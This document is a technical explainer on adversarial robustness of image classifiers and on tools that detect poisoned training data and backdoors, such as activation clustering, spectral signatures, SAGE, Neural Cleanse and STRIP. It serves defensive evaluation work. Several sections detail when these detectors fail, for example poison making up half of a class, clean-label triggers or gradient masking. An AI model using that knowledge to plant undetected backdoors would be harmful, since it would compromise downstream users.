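Models with provable robustness can be much less accurate. One verified CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 44.73%. Its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. The best models without such a proof score far higher against known attacks, but a new attack could lower their scores by an unknown amount.

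Randomised smoothing works with larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. It returns the class that the network chooses most often across many copies of an input with Gaussian noise added. A small change to the input can shift the votes only so far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if the leading class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

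R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32.

The program has to estimate p from a sample, which limits the radius R it can certify. If all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which gives an R of about 0.62. A larger radius needs more copies or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to classify. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the bare network to avoid running it a thousand times per image has no guarantee.

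A certificate covers one input, one set of weights and one perturbation limit. The certified prediction may be wrong, since a model can misclassify a sign consistently across the whole permitted range. Further training invalidates the certificate because it changes the weights. A backdoor trigger such as the yellow square on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so an ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 doesn't cover it.

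### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Some defences cause gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker but leaves most of the adversarial examples in place. The model then looks robust because gradient-based tests no longer find those examples.

Suppose the developer of the three-value classifier rounds every input to one decimal place before scoring it. A tiny change to an input then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient method leaves the input unchanged. The model would appear to withstand any ε. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and move the values in the same directions as before. The model's answer then changes once ε passes 0.15. Rounding raised the threshold slightly, from 0.114 to 0.15, but helped far less than the first test suggested.

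Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a standard form of adaptive attack that replaces a hard-to-differentiate step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If a defence relies on random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If it has a separate detector, the attacker can try to fool the classifier and the detector together.

MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, shows how much this matters. RobustBench reports results for models with and without the add-on. For models with it, RobustBench also reports results under a stronger attack that uses BPDA. All figures are robust accuracies in percent.

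| Data and network | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

The add-on seems to gain each of the three models one or two points under AutoAttack, but all three score below the originals under the stronger attack. AutoAttack is a good default, but its set of attacks is fixed, so anyone can design a defense that evades them, deliberately or by accident.

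Tests have sometimes overestimated robustness by larger margins. One defence based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% accuracy under attack when testers reused adversarial examples made for its underlying model. Another defence, which keeps only the most active neurons in each layer, had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% after more restarts. An adaptive attack on a different model with the same defence reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

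RobustBench restricts entries whose defences merely make particular attacks fail, though it makes an exception for models with provable robustness. It also invites users to submit better attacks and refers them to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues. The guide's checks are simple enough to run on a checkpoint. Gradient masking, or a broken attack, is likely if:

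- the fast gradient method succeeds more often than PGD;
- a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails;
- random noise finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful;
- the attack still fails on some images when there is no limit on ε.

The last check works because an attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace a stop sign with a plain grey image, so any attack that still can't fool the model has a fault. Passing all five checks doesn't show that a model is robust, and a developer with an unusual defence still needs someone to design an attack on it.

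### The same attack in different libraries

A test can also fail because of the library it uses. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The implementations came from six libraries and from the attacks' original code, and each could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

They scored each implementation on "optimality", which compares its changes to each image with the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. An implementation that matched the smallest change for every image would score 100%, and larger changes would lower the score. None reached 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several attacks.

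The most striking result for ART users involved APGD, the adaptive version of PGD in AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 norm, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. With ℓ∞, the norm most people use, the scores were closer, at 97.5% and 77.5%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the 26% figure without saying that it applies only to ℓ1, so readers could easily mistake it for a general result about ART.

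The gap arose because ART's default setting started the attack from five random points, while the original code started from one. ART's version therefore used up its limited number of passes before it could search for smaller changes. Without that limit, the gap might be smaller, since restarts usually make an attack stronger. Developers with limited computation can easily fix the problem by reducing the restarts to one.

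An attack's original code doesn't always perform best either. On ImageNet with ℓ∞, the original APGD scored 39.1%, while the version in AdvLib, another attack library, scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the ratio-based loss.

Even without a limit on ε, Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only about 40% of images, and ART's DeepFool fooled them on about 85%. Cinà and colleagues also found bugs that made attacks crash, including one in Torchattacks and one in Foolbox. Implementations from AdvLib and Foolbox were often among the best, while those from ART, CleverHans and DeepRobust were less consistent.

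These results date from 2024, and later releases may have fixed some of the faults, but the results are still a good reason to repeat the main attack in a second library on the same images. If the two robust accuracies differ by more than chance would explain, the lower one is closer to the model's true robust accuracy, provided that both libraries used the same limit on changes to the images and checked that the changed images were valid.

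### How robust are the best models?

The table below combines figures from RobustBench and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 models from the leaderboard with ordinary models. The last column shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy robust models lose, on average, relative to ordinary models with the same or a similar design.

| Data and limit | Best robust accuracy (%) | Same model's clean accuracy (%) | Average loss of clean accuracy |
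|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71 | 93.68 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28* | 95.51 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66 | 75.22 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12* | 78.80 | 8.52 |

The asterisks mark models that use MeanSparse. Both figures come from AutoAttack alone, so the true values may be lower.

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy has risen from about 44% for the Madry model to almost 74%. Part of this gain comes from much larger networks and more training data, including an extra 300 million synthetic images for the leading model. Attacks within the limit still fool that model on about one in five images that it would otherwise classify correctly. A developer whose road-sign classifier has 43 classes and limited data can probably expect a result closer to CIFAR-100's.

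Improving robustness also tends to lower accuracy on clean inputs, apart from any side effects on other risks. The loss varies widely between models, and two of the 186 scored slightly higher than the ordinary models chosen for comparison. Bunzel had to use a similar design rather than an exact match for about half of the comparisons, all on the CIFAR data sets. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because it uses only exact matches.

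According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Later papers report progress, but mostly on their own tests. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that an add-on raised the robust accuracy of a small adversarially trained network by 4.99 points on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. After MeanSparse, it seems wise to wait for other researchers to attack the add-on before relying on this result.

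Scionis and colleagues object to ranking models at a single ε because one model may be more robust to tiny changes and another to slightly larger ones, so the choice of ε can decide which ranks first. When they varied ε on ImageNet with ℓ∞, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε, using attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image. In the three-value example, such an attack would return 0.114, and the input would count as robust at every ε below that.

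They also built new sets of attacks with an adjustable budget. With ℓ∞, these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences not used to design them. With ℓ2, the sets did so on 12 of the 13 using 4,000 passes. A developer could use a small budget at each checkpoint and a larger one for the final model.

All of these limits suit images much better than tables. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, point out that attacks designed for images often produce impossible records. A table might store a customer's job status as three columns, with a 1 in the correct column and 0 in the others. An image attack could change these to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which isn't a valid job status. A model's failure on that record is weak evidence that it is insecure, because a real attacker couldn't submit the record.

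AURORA, a free tool, can round values and restore a single active category after each attack. It also gives less weight to successful attacks that need implausibly large changes. ART can run several of the same attacks on tabular data, but developers should check that the altered records could exist before counting them as failures.

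## How do the tools find poisoned examples in a training set?

Two of the detectors in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for poisoned examples by examining a network's activations, the outputs of one of its layers. A network that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, and the response shows up in the activations. A small trigger is hard to find by comparing raw pixels because photographs of the same object, such as a road sign, already differ in light, angle and background.

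The developer therefore has to train a network on the suspect data before either detector can run. The developer then uses the detector to flag suspicious examples, deletes or relabels them, and trains again. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The first network should stay in the test environment because it may contain a working backdoor.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a network can give two images the same answer for different reasons. It classifies a real speed-limit sign by the features of speed-limit signs. It classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit because of the square, while still responding to the features of a stop sign. The method looks for this difference:

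1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and save the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Take one class at a time and compress each image's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split the class into two groups with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two group averages and updates the averages until the groups settle.
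5. Decide whether either group is poison.

The last step is the difficult one, because k-means returns two groups even when the whole class is clean. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding:

- **Relative size.** In a poisoned class, the smaller group was usually about as large as the planted share. Clean classes often split close to half and half, but two of the ten tested split 70/30.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer each image lies to its own group than to the other one. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned classes 0.13 or more, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separated them all.
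- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The developer removes the suspect group, trains a new network on the rest and uses it to classify the removed images. They divide the number that get their original label by the number that get the most common other label. A result below 1 suggests poison.

Exclusionary reclassification worked best. Its ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The method also indicates which class the planted images came from, but it requires another training run. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists it as an optional second check.

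A person can also check a flagged group. ART can build a mosaic of the images in each group. In Chen and colleagues' road-sign test, the mosaic of images labeled as speed limit signs was full of stop signs with sticky notes on them. For film reviews, they listed the most prominent words in each group, and the trigger, "travelerthehorse", appeared near the top.

Activation clustering sorted 99.97% of images correctly on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, which shows how much the trained network contributes. Activation clustering had no errors on road signs or film reviews, and it still worked when a class mixed several kinds of image or the poison came from several classes.

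These attacks were easy to detect because every planted example had a conspicuous trigger and a wrong label. IBM Research claimed good results only for "known backdoor attacks" when it added the method to ART. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the two groups don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images.

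A developer who knows which images are poisoned can repair the network without starting again. Chen and colleagues gave the planted digits their correct labels and continued training on those images alone. This reduced the error rate from about a third to under 2% in every class. It took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for training from scratch on the full data set.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image a score instead of sorting images into groups. For a class with n images, let rᵢ be the activations for image i, written as a list of numbers. The detector then does the following:

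1. Compute the average activations of the class, r̄.
2. Centre the activations by subtracting r̄ from each rᵢ.
3. Find v, the direction along which the centred activations vary most. In linear algebra this is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred activations.
4. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction, sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

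Suppose a class has ten clean images at position 0 along v and one poisoned image at position 11. The average position is 1, so each clean image scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and the poisoned one scores (11 − 1)² = 100. The method works because a small group far from the rest barely moves the average.

Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the two groups reliably if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 8σ apart if 9% of the class is poisoned, and more than 24σ apart if 1% is. The detector can also succeed with smaller gaps, but without this guarantee.

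The method was tested on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 planted images to a class of 5,000. One round of removal left no planted images in nine of the 16 runs in the main results. The worst run left 57 of 250, and also had the weakest backdoor, with an attack success rate of 74.2%. A trigger that the network has only partly learned probably leaves a weaker trace in the activations. Retraining on the remaining data in that run still cut the attack success rate to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network that had never been trained on the poisoned images. The method failed when applied to the raw pixels.

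The removal rule discards many clean images. It removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images from every class, because the developer doesn't know which class is the target. With an estimate of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean. With ART's default estimate of 33%, the same rule would remove almost half of every class.

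Wrong labels also help the tools find poisoned examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned images are correctly labeled. In most of the paper's tests, spectral signatures found none of the planted images.

### Reject on negative impact and the provenance defence

ART's version of reject on negative impact (RONI) compares a classifier's performance when trained with and without the suspect example. Adding any example shifts accuracy slightly, so the detector can first measure the typical shift on a calibration set and then look for unusually large drops.

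The provenance defence makes a similar comparison for whole sources of data. ART has one version for developers with trusted validation data and another for those without. The defence's report lists the suspect sources and the change in performance for each. Grouping examples by source helps when each bad example does too little harm to measure by itself. But an attacker can weaken the test by spreading the poison across many sources or falsifying the record of where it came from.

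Both methods need repeated retraining. Testing 50,000 images one by one takes about 35 days if each retraining takes one minute. Chen and colleagues consider this infeasible for deep networks, although it may be practical for a small, fast classifier or a data set with only a few sources. They also point out that neither method is suited to detecting backdoors, because the validation images don't contain the trigger.

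### Combining two detectors in aegis-scan

Activation clustering and spectral signatures use the same activations, so a developer can run both after a single training run. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) combines them in aegis-scan, a free command-line tool. The tool converts each image's spectral score into a rank from 0 to 1 within its class, then averages that rank with a clustering flag, which is 1 for images in a suspiciously small group and 0 for the rest. To avoid flagging half of every clean class, it ignores any group that makes up more than 35% of its class.

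Tamang tested the tool on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. Tamang poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set and ran each combination of dataset and poisoning rate with five random seeds, for a total of 40 training runs. The trigger was always a bright square of 3 × 3 pixels near the bottom-right corner, and every planted image had a wrong label. The table shows averages over the five seeds.

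| Data | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | Clustering, true-positive rate | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 | 0.963 |
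| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.0% | 0.545 | 0.545 |

Clustering accounts for most of the near-perfect results on the X-rays. At the 10% poisoning rate, it found at least 466 of the 471 planted images in every run and flagged no clean ones. Tamang doesn't claim that the combined score beats clustering alone.

Both detectors failed on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. Clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, so the combined score equaled the spectral score, which did little better than guessing. The backdoor had an attack success rate of 97.2%.

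The study is a single-author preprint that uses one simple trigger and images at most 32 pixels wide, so its good results are weak evidence of how well detection works on subtler attacks. The failure is more informative, because a simple attack with a visible trigger should be easy to catch.

### Why both detectors failed

The two papers that introduced these methods report poison as a share of the target class, while Tamang reports it as a share of the whole training set. The larger amount that Tran and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, 500 images, is about the same as Tamang's smallest. Tamang's largest amount is ten times that, all in one class.

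If the target class makes up a share q of the training set before the attack, and the attacker relabels a share p of the set from other classes, the poisoned share of the target class becomes

p / (p + q)

CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so the target class's share of the clean data, q, is 10%. At poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, poisoned examples therefore make up 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class.

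The 35% limit fits the clustering results. When 33% of the target class is poisoned, the poisoned group falls just below the limit and clustering finds nearly all of it. At 50%, neither half is small enough to flag. The X-ray target class starts with about 26% of the data, so its poisoned share reaches only 28% at the highest poisoning rate, and clustering still works. Tamang offers the same explanation but calls it unconfirmed, because nobody has looked at the groups that k-means formed before the 35% rule discarded them. Printing the group sizes would show whether the explanation is correct.

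Tamang leaves the spectral failure unexplained, but Tran and colleagues' proof suggests a cause. Let Δ be the distance between the average clean image and the average poisoned image, and ε the poisoned share of the class. The average of the whole class lies εΔ from the clean group and (1 − ε)Δ from the poisoned group. The ratio of these distances is (1 − ε)/ε, which equals q/p, and squaring it gives the ratio of typical scores:

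- At a 1% poisoning rate, poisoned images score about 100 times as high as clean ones.
- At 5%, they score about 4 times as high.
- At 10%, the two groups score the same.

In the earlier example, equal numbers of images at positions 0 and 11 would put the average at 5.5, and every image would score 30.25.

The measured AUROC values fall steadily on both data sets, rather than collapsing only at 50% as expected, but much of this fall comes from how aegis-scan ranks the images. It ranks each class separately, so the most unusual clean images in every other class rank as high as the poisoned images in the target class. Even a detector that separated the target class perfectly couldn't reach an AUROC of 1. One can use the class sizes to calculate the maximum possible AUROC and the AUROC within the target class that would produce each measured value, but Tamang reports neither.

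| Data | Poisoning rate | Measured AUROC | Ceiling with perfect separation | Implied AUROC within target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.58 |

Within the target class, spectral signatures separated poisoned X-rays from clean ones almost perfectly and did well on CIFAR-10 up to a poisoned share of 33%. They failed only at 50%, as expected from the argument about distances, though this is still indirect evidence for it. A developer could test the argument more directly by plotting the projections before squaring them, which should show two clumps on opposite sides of the average. The plot would not show which clump is poisoned.

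The ranking also limits the tool's stricter rule, which flags an image only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top tenth of its class. In one X-ray run at the 5% rate, the target class had 1,449 images, 235 of them poisoned. However well the detectors worked, the rule could flag only about 145 images, a tenth of the class, and it caught exactly 145.

The number of classes matters because both methods depend on poison being a minority of its class. With 43 equally large classes of road sign, a poisoning rate of 2.3% would make up half of the target class. Counting the labels is a useful check that needs no training, provided the expected class sizes are known. In the failed CIFAR-10 test, where the classes should have been equal, a count would have shown that the target class had grown from 5,000 images to 10,000 while the other nine had shrunk to about 4,400 on average.

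### False alarms on clean data

Tamang also ran the tool on unpoisoned data. Clustering raised no false alarms on the X-rays. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 1,731 of 50,000 images with one random seed, 1,499 with another, and none with the other three. Only the seed changed between runs, so a developer who ran the tool once could get either no false alarms or well over a thousand.

Tamang has no explanation for this. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images, so the two counts equal 34.6% and 30.0% of a class. The tool would flag counts like these if k-means split one clean class unevenly and the smaller group fell just under the 35% limit. This is plausible because Chen and colleagues found 70/30 splits in clean classes.

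Changing the limit wouldn't solve the problem. The poisoned group at the 5% rate made up 33% of its class, which is between the percentages for the two false alarms, so size alone can't distinguish poisoned groups from clean ones. A developer should look at the flagged images or run exclusionary reclassification before deleting anything, because deleting 1,731 clean images from one class could do more harm than the poison.

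### What label-error tools can catch

Cleanlab, a free Python library, looks for wrong labels, whatever their cause. For each example, it needs class probabilities from a classifier that was not trained on that example. Developers usually get these by cross-validation, in which they split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, predict class probabilities for the fifth, and repeat for each part. Cleanlab then flags examples for which the classifier gives a high probability to a class other than the given label. The threshold for a high probability varies by class and depends on the probability the classifier usually gives that class when it is the given label.

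This works well for honest mistakes, such as a few stop signs that an annotator labelled as speed limits. It may also catch crude poisoning in which the attacker changes labels at random.

A backdoor is harder to detect, even when every planted image has a wrong label. The planted images are spread across all five parts, so each classifier trains on some of them and learns the trigger. Given a held-out stop sign with a yellow square, the classifier predicts "speed limit". This matches the planted label, which leaves Cleanlab no mismatch to flag. Cleanlab is therefore less likely to find a backdoor that works well. Exclusionary reclassification avoids this problem by removing the whole suspect group before training the new network. A developer could get a similar benefit by giving Cleanlab the predictions of a classifier trained only on trusted data.

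Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labeled images, so there are no label errors for a label-error tool to find in them. The tool might still flag some of these images because they look unusual for their class, but it is not designed to detect poisoning.

### Starting from verified examples

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, approach clean-label poisoning differently by assuming that an expert has closely examined a few training images and knows which are clean and which are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, 22 images are enough: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images in total.

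SAGE doesn't need a model trained on the suspect data. It uses a separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, that turns each image into a list of 256 numbers so that similar images get similar lists. The detector compares a suspect image i with each verified image j and computes

ĝᵢ = Σ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ)

Here simᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. gⱼ is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. The tool removes the suspect image if the weighted vote ĝᵢ is at least 0.5. With 20 clean images and 2 poisoned ones, the clean images outnumber the poisoned ones ten to one. If τ is 13 and the similarities within each group are equal, the tool removes the suspect image only if its similarity to the poisoned images is at least about 0.18 higher than its similarity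 to the clean ones.

Han and colleagues first tried three triggerless attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image. Each attack planted 500 images in CIFAR-10. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of them and removed 769 to 995 images in total, so about a third to a half of the removed images were clean. Deep k-NN, which flags an image when its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours, found only 19 to 219 of the 500. This supports the view that checking labels is a weak way to detect clean-label poison.

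The number of planted images a detector finds is better evidence of how well it works than the reported attack success rate. Against an attack called gradient matching, Deep k-NN removed 205 images, including 19 of the 500 planted ones, yet the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%, a surprisingly large loss from deleting 0.4% of the data. Something else may have differed between the training of the defended and undefended models.

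They also tested four clean-label backdoors, each planted in 10% of the target class. The table gives the percentage attack success rate after cleaning and retraining. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by making the estimates of each class's average and spread less sensitive to outliers.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
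| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 27.2 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 46.2 | 93.8 | 56.1 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 34.0 | 93.8 | 76.1 |

Activation clustering did best on Narcissus, though it lowered clean accuracy by five points, and it had almost no effect on the other three attacks. SAGE made all four attacks less successful, but they still worked 27% to 46% of the time.

The main difficulty is finding the first two poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this kind. SAGE is therefore most useful after an incident, once investigators have traced a fault to particular training examples. It also relies on the remaining poison resembling the known examples, so a second, unrelated attack could go unnoticed. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if the expert wrongly certifies a poisoned image as clean.

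The choice of clean examples also matters. In one comparison, picking them at random instead of evenly across the classes raised the number of clean images removed from about 200 to between 1,500 and 2,200. Speed is less of a concern, since checking 50,000 images took four minutes once the comparison network was ready.

### Object-detection models

Activation clustering and spectral signatures sort training images by class. This doesn't suit object detection because one street photograph may contain a stop sign, two cars and a pedestrian, each with its own label and a box marking its position. An attacker could make the model mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there.

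*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Dutch research organisation TNO, looks for visible patches in the images without using the labels or the model. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs tends to rebuild an unfamiliar patch badly. The tool averages the rebuilding error within each window of 25 × 25 pixels and flags an image if its worst window has an unusually high error compared with a set of clean images.

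The AUROC was 0.94 to 0.97 on three data sets, with patches of 25 × 25 pixels in images of 320 × 320. One data set was a small collection of military and civilian vehicles, where 99 clean images were enough for the comparison. The autoencoder was trained on a different, general collection, so a developer doesn't need a large clean set from their own field.

Smaller patches were much harder to find. The AUROC was 0.53 at 15 × 15 pixels and 0.50, the same as guessing, at 10 × 10. A 10 × 10 patch covers only 16% of the window, so averaging hides most of its error. A smaller window raised the AUROC for the 10 × 10 patch to just 0.63. Patches with little contrast were also harder to find, and Liezenga and colleagues expect the tool to do poorly on attacks that don't use a patch.

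The attack was fairly weak on the vehicle images. With 30% of the training images poisoned, it succeeded 17% to 39% of the time across two models and nine patch sizes. The models often misclassified clean images in the same way, so the wrong labels may have done more damage than the patch. Testing the model on correctly labelled images could reveal such an attack without a special detector.

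## How do the tools find a backdoor in a trained classifier?

A company that downloads a road-sign classifier usually receives the weights but not the training images, so it can't run activation clustering or spectral signatures. It doesn't know the trigger either, and there are too many possible triggers to try them all. A square of 3 × 3 colour pixels has 27 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁶⁵ patterns at each position on the sign.

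The tester has a checkpoint and, usually, a few clean images. Some tools use these to search for a change to the images that acts like a trigger. Others check inputs while the model is in use, and still others try to remove any backdoor without first testing for one.

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Turning every kind of road sign into a convincing speed-limit sign normally means changing much of each image. If the network has a backdoor, a small yellow square may be enough. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how the method looks for such shortcuts:

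1. Pick a class t and suppose that it is the target class.
2. Search for the smallest change that makes the network classify images of every other class as t.
3. Repeat the search for every class.
4. Flag a class if its change is abnormally small.

The change consists of a pattern p and a mask m, which is a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern:

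x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Gradient descent adjusts the mask and pattern, while the network's weights stay fixed, to minimise

Σ L(F(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over the clean images and is small when the network assigns them to t. The second term is the total of the mask values, so it penalises large masks. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a network has ten classes and the searches give masks of size 60, 55, 62, 58, 61, 57, 59, 63, 56 and 12. The median is 58.5. The median distance from that value, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 3.71. The last mask is 46.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 46.5 ÷ 3.71, or about 12.5. The usual cut-off is 2, and the next smallest mask has an index of 0.9.

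The median matters because the outlier barely affects it. The same mask would score only about 3 with the ordinary mean and standard deviation, because it lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

For each class it flags, the tool produces an image of the suspected trigger. The tester can paste this trigger onto new images, measure its attack success rate, and then retrain the network on correctly labeled images that contain it.

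### False alarms and missed triggers

A cut-off of 2 is low. If the smallest mask in the example had been 50 instead of 12, its index would be 2.3 and Neural Cleanse would flag the class, even though the mask would be only 15% smaller than the median. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that this cut-off sometimes produces very high false-positive rates.

False alarms become more likely as the number of classes grows. If the mask sizes of clean classes were independent and normally distributed, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling below the cut-off. About 21% of clean networks with ten classes would then have at least one false alarm, compared with 63% of those with 43 classes. Real mask sizes won't follow this pattern exactly, but a tester with a 43-class model should calibrate the cut-off on models known to be clean.

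Some classes are also easy to imitate. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse found a near-perfect "trigger" for an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 class. The pattern looked like an aeroplane, so the network classified it as "airplane". The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real patch.

Neural Cleanse is likely to miss a backdoor that doesn't fit its assumptions:

- A source-specific trigger works on only one class, such as stop signs. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that also works on every other sign, and that change may need a large mask.
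- In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each class to a different one. Many masks are then small and none stands out. If all ten were about 12, the median would be 12 too.
- A colour filter or a slight warping alters the whole image in a way that a pasted pattern can't easily copy.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) applied a related search to backdoors with warping triggers. The recovered triggers were small for both clean and backdoored pairs of classes, so their size didn't distinguish the two.

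### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check each input as it reaches the deployed model. An ordinary prediction should change when someone lays other images over the input, whereas a strong trigger may keep forcing the same answer. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method on Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the procedure beyond images:

1. Make N copies of the input.
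2. Alter each copy differently, for example by mixing it with a different clean image.
3. Run the copies through the model and measure the entropy of its predictions.
4. Flag the input if the entropy is below a threshold.

Entropy measures how spread out the class probabilities are: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. When a stop sign is mixed with another sign, the network might assign equal probability to four classes, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. If the image has a yellow square and the network still assigns 99% to "speed limit" and the other 1% to a single class, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Testers can set the threshold by running clean images through the same steps.

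STRIP needs a trigger that works on almost any image. If a yellow square triggers the backdoor only on stop signs, the pictures STRIP mixes in hide the stop sign and may keep the backdoor from activating. The network's answers then vary as they would for a clean input, so STRIP can miss the backdoor. Mixing may also obscure a faint trigger spread across the whole image.

The method can't show that a checkpoint is safe to release, because it can't detect a backdoor until someone submits an image with the trigger. A developer who still has the training images could run the method on those.

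### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without looking for the trigger. It uses the observation that some neurons respond to the trigger but stay almost silent on clean images:

1. Run clean images through the network and record how active each neuron in a late layer is.
2. Remove the least active neurons, stopping before clean accuracy falls too far.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean images.

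Fine-tuning alone often fails to remove a backdoor because clean images barely activate the backdoor's neurons, so the weights of those neurons hardly change. Pruning alone fails if the attacker expected it and put the backdoor in neurons that clean images also use, but fine-tuning can change those neurons.

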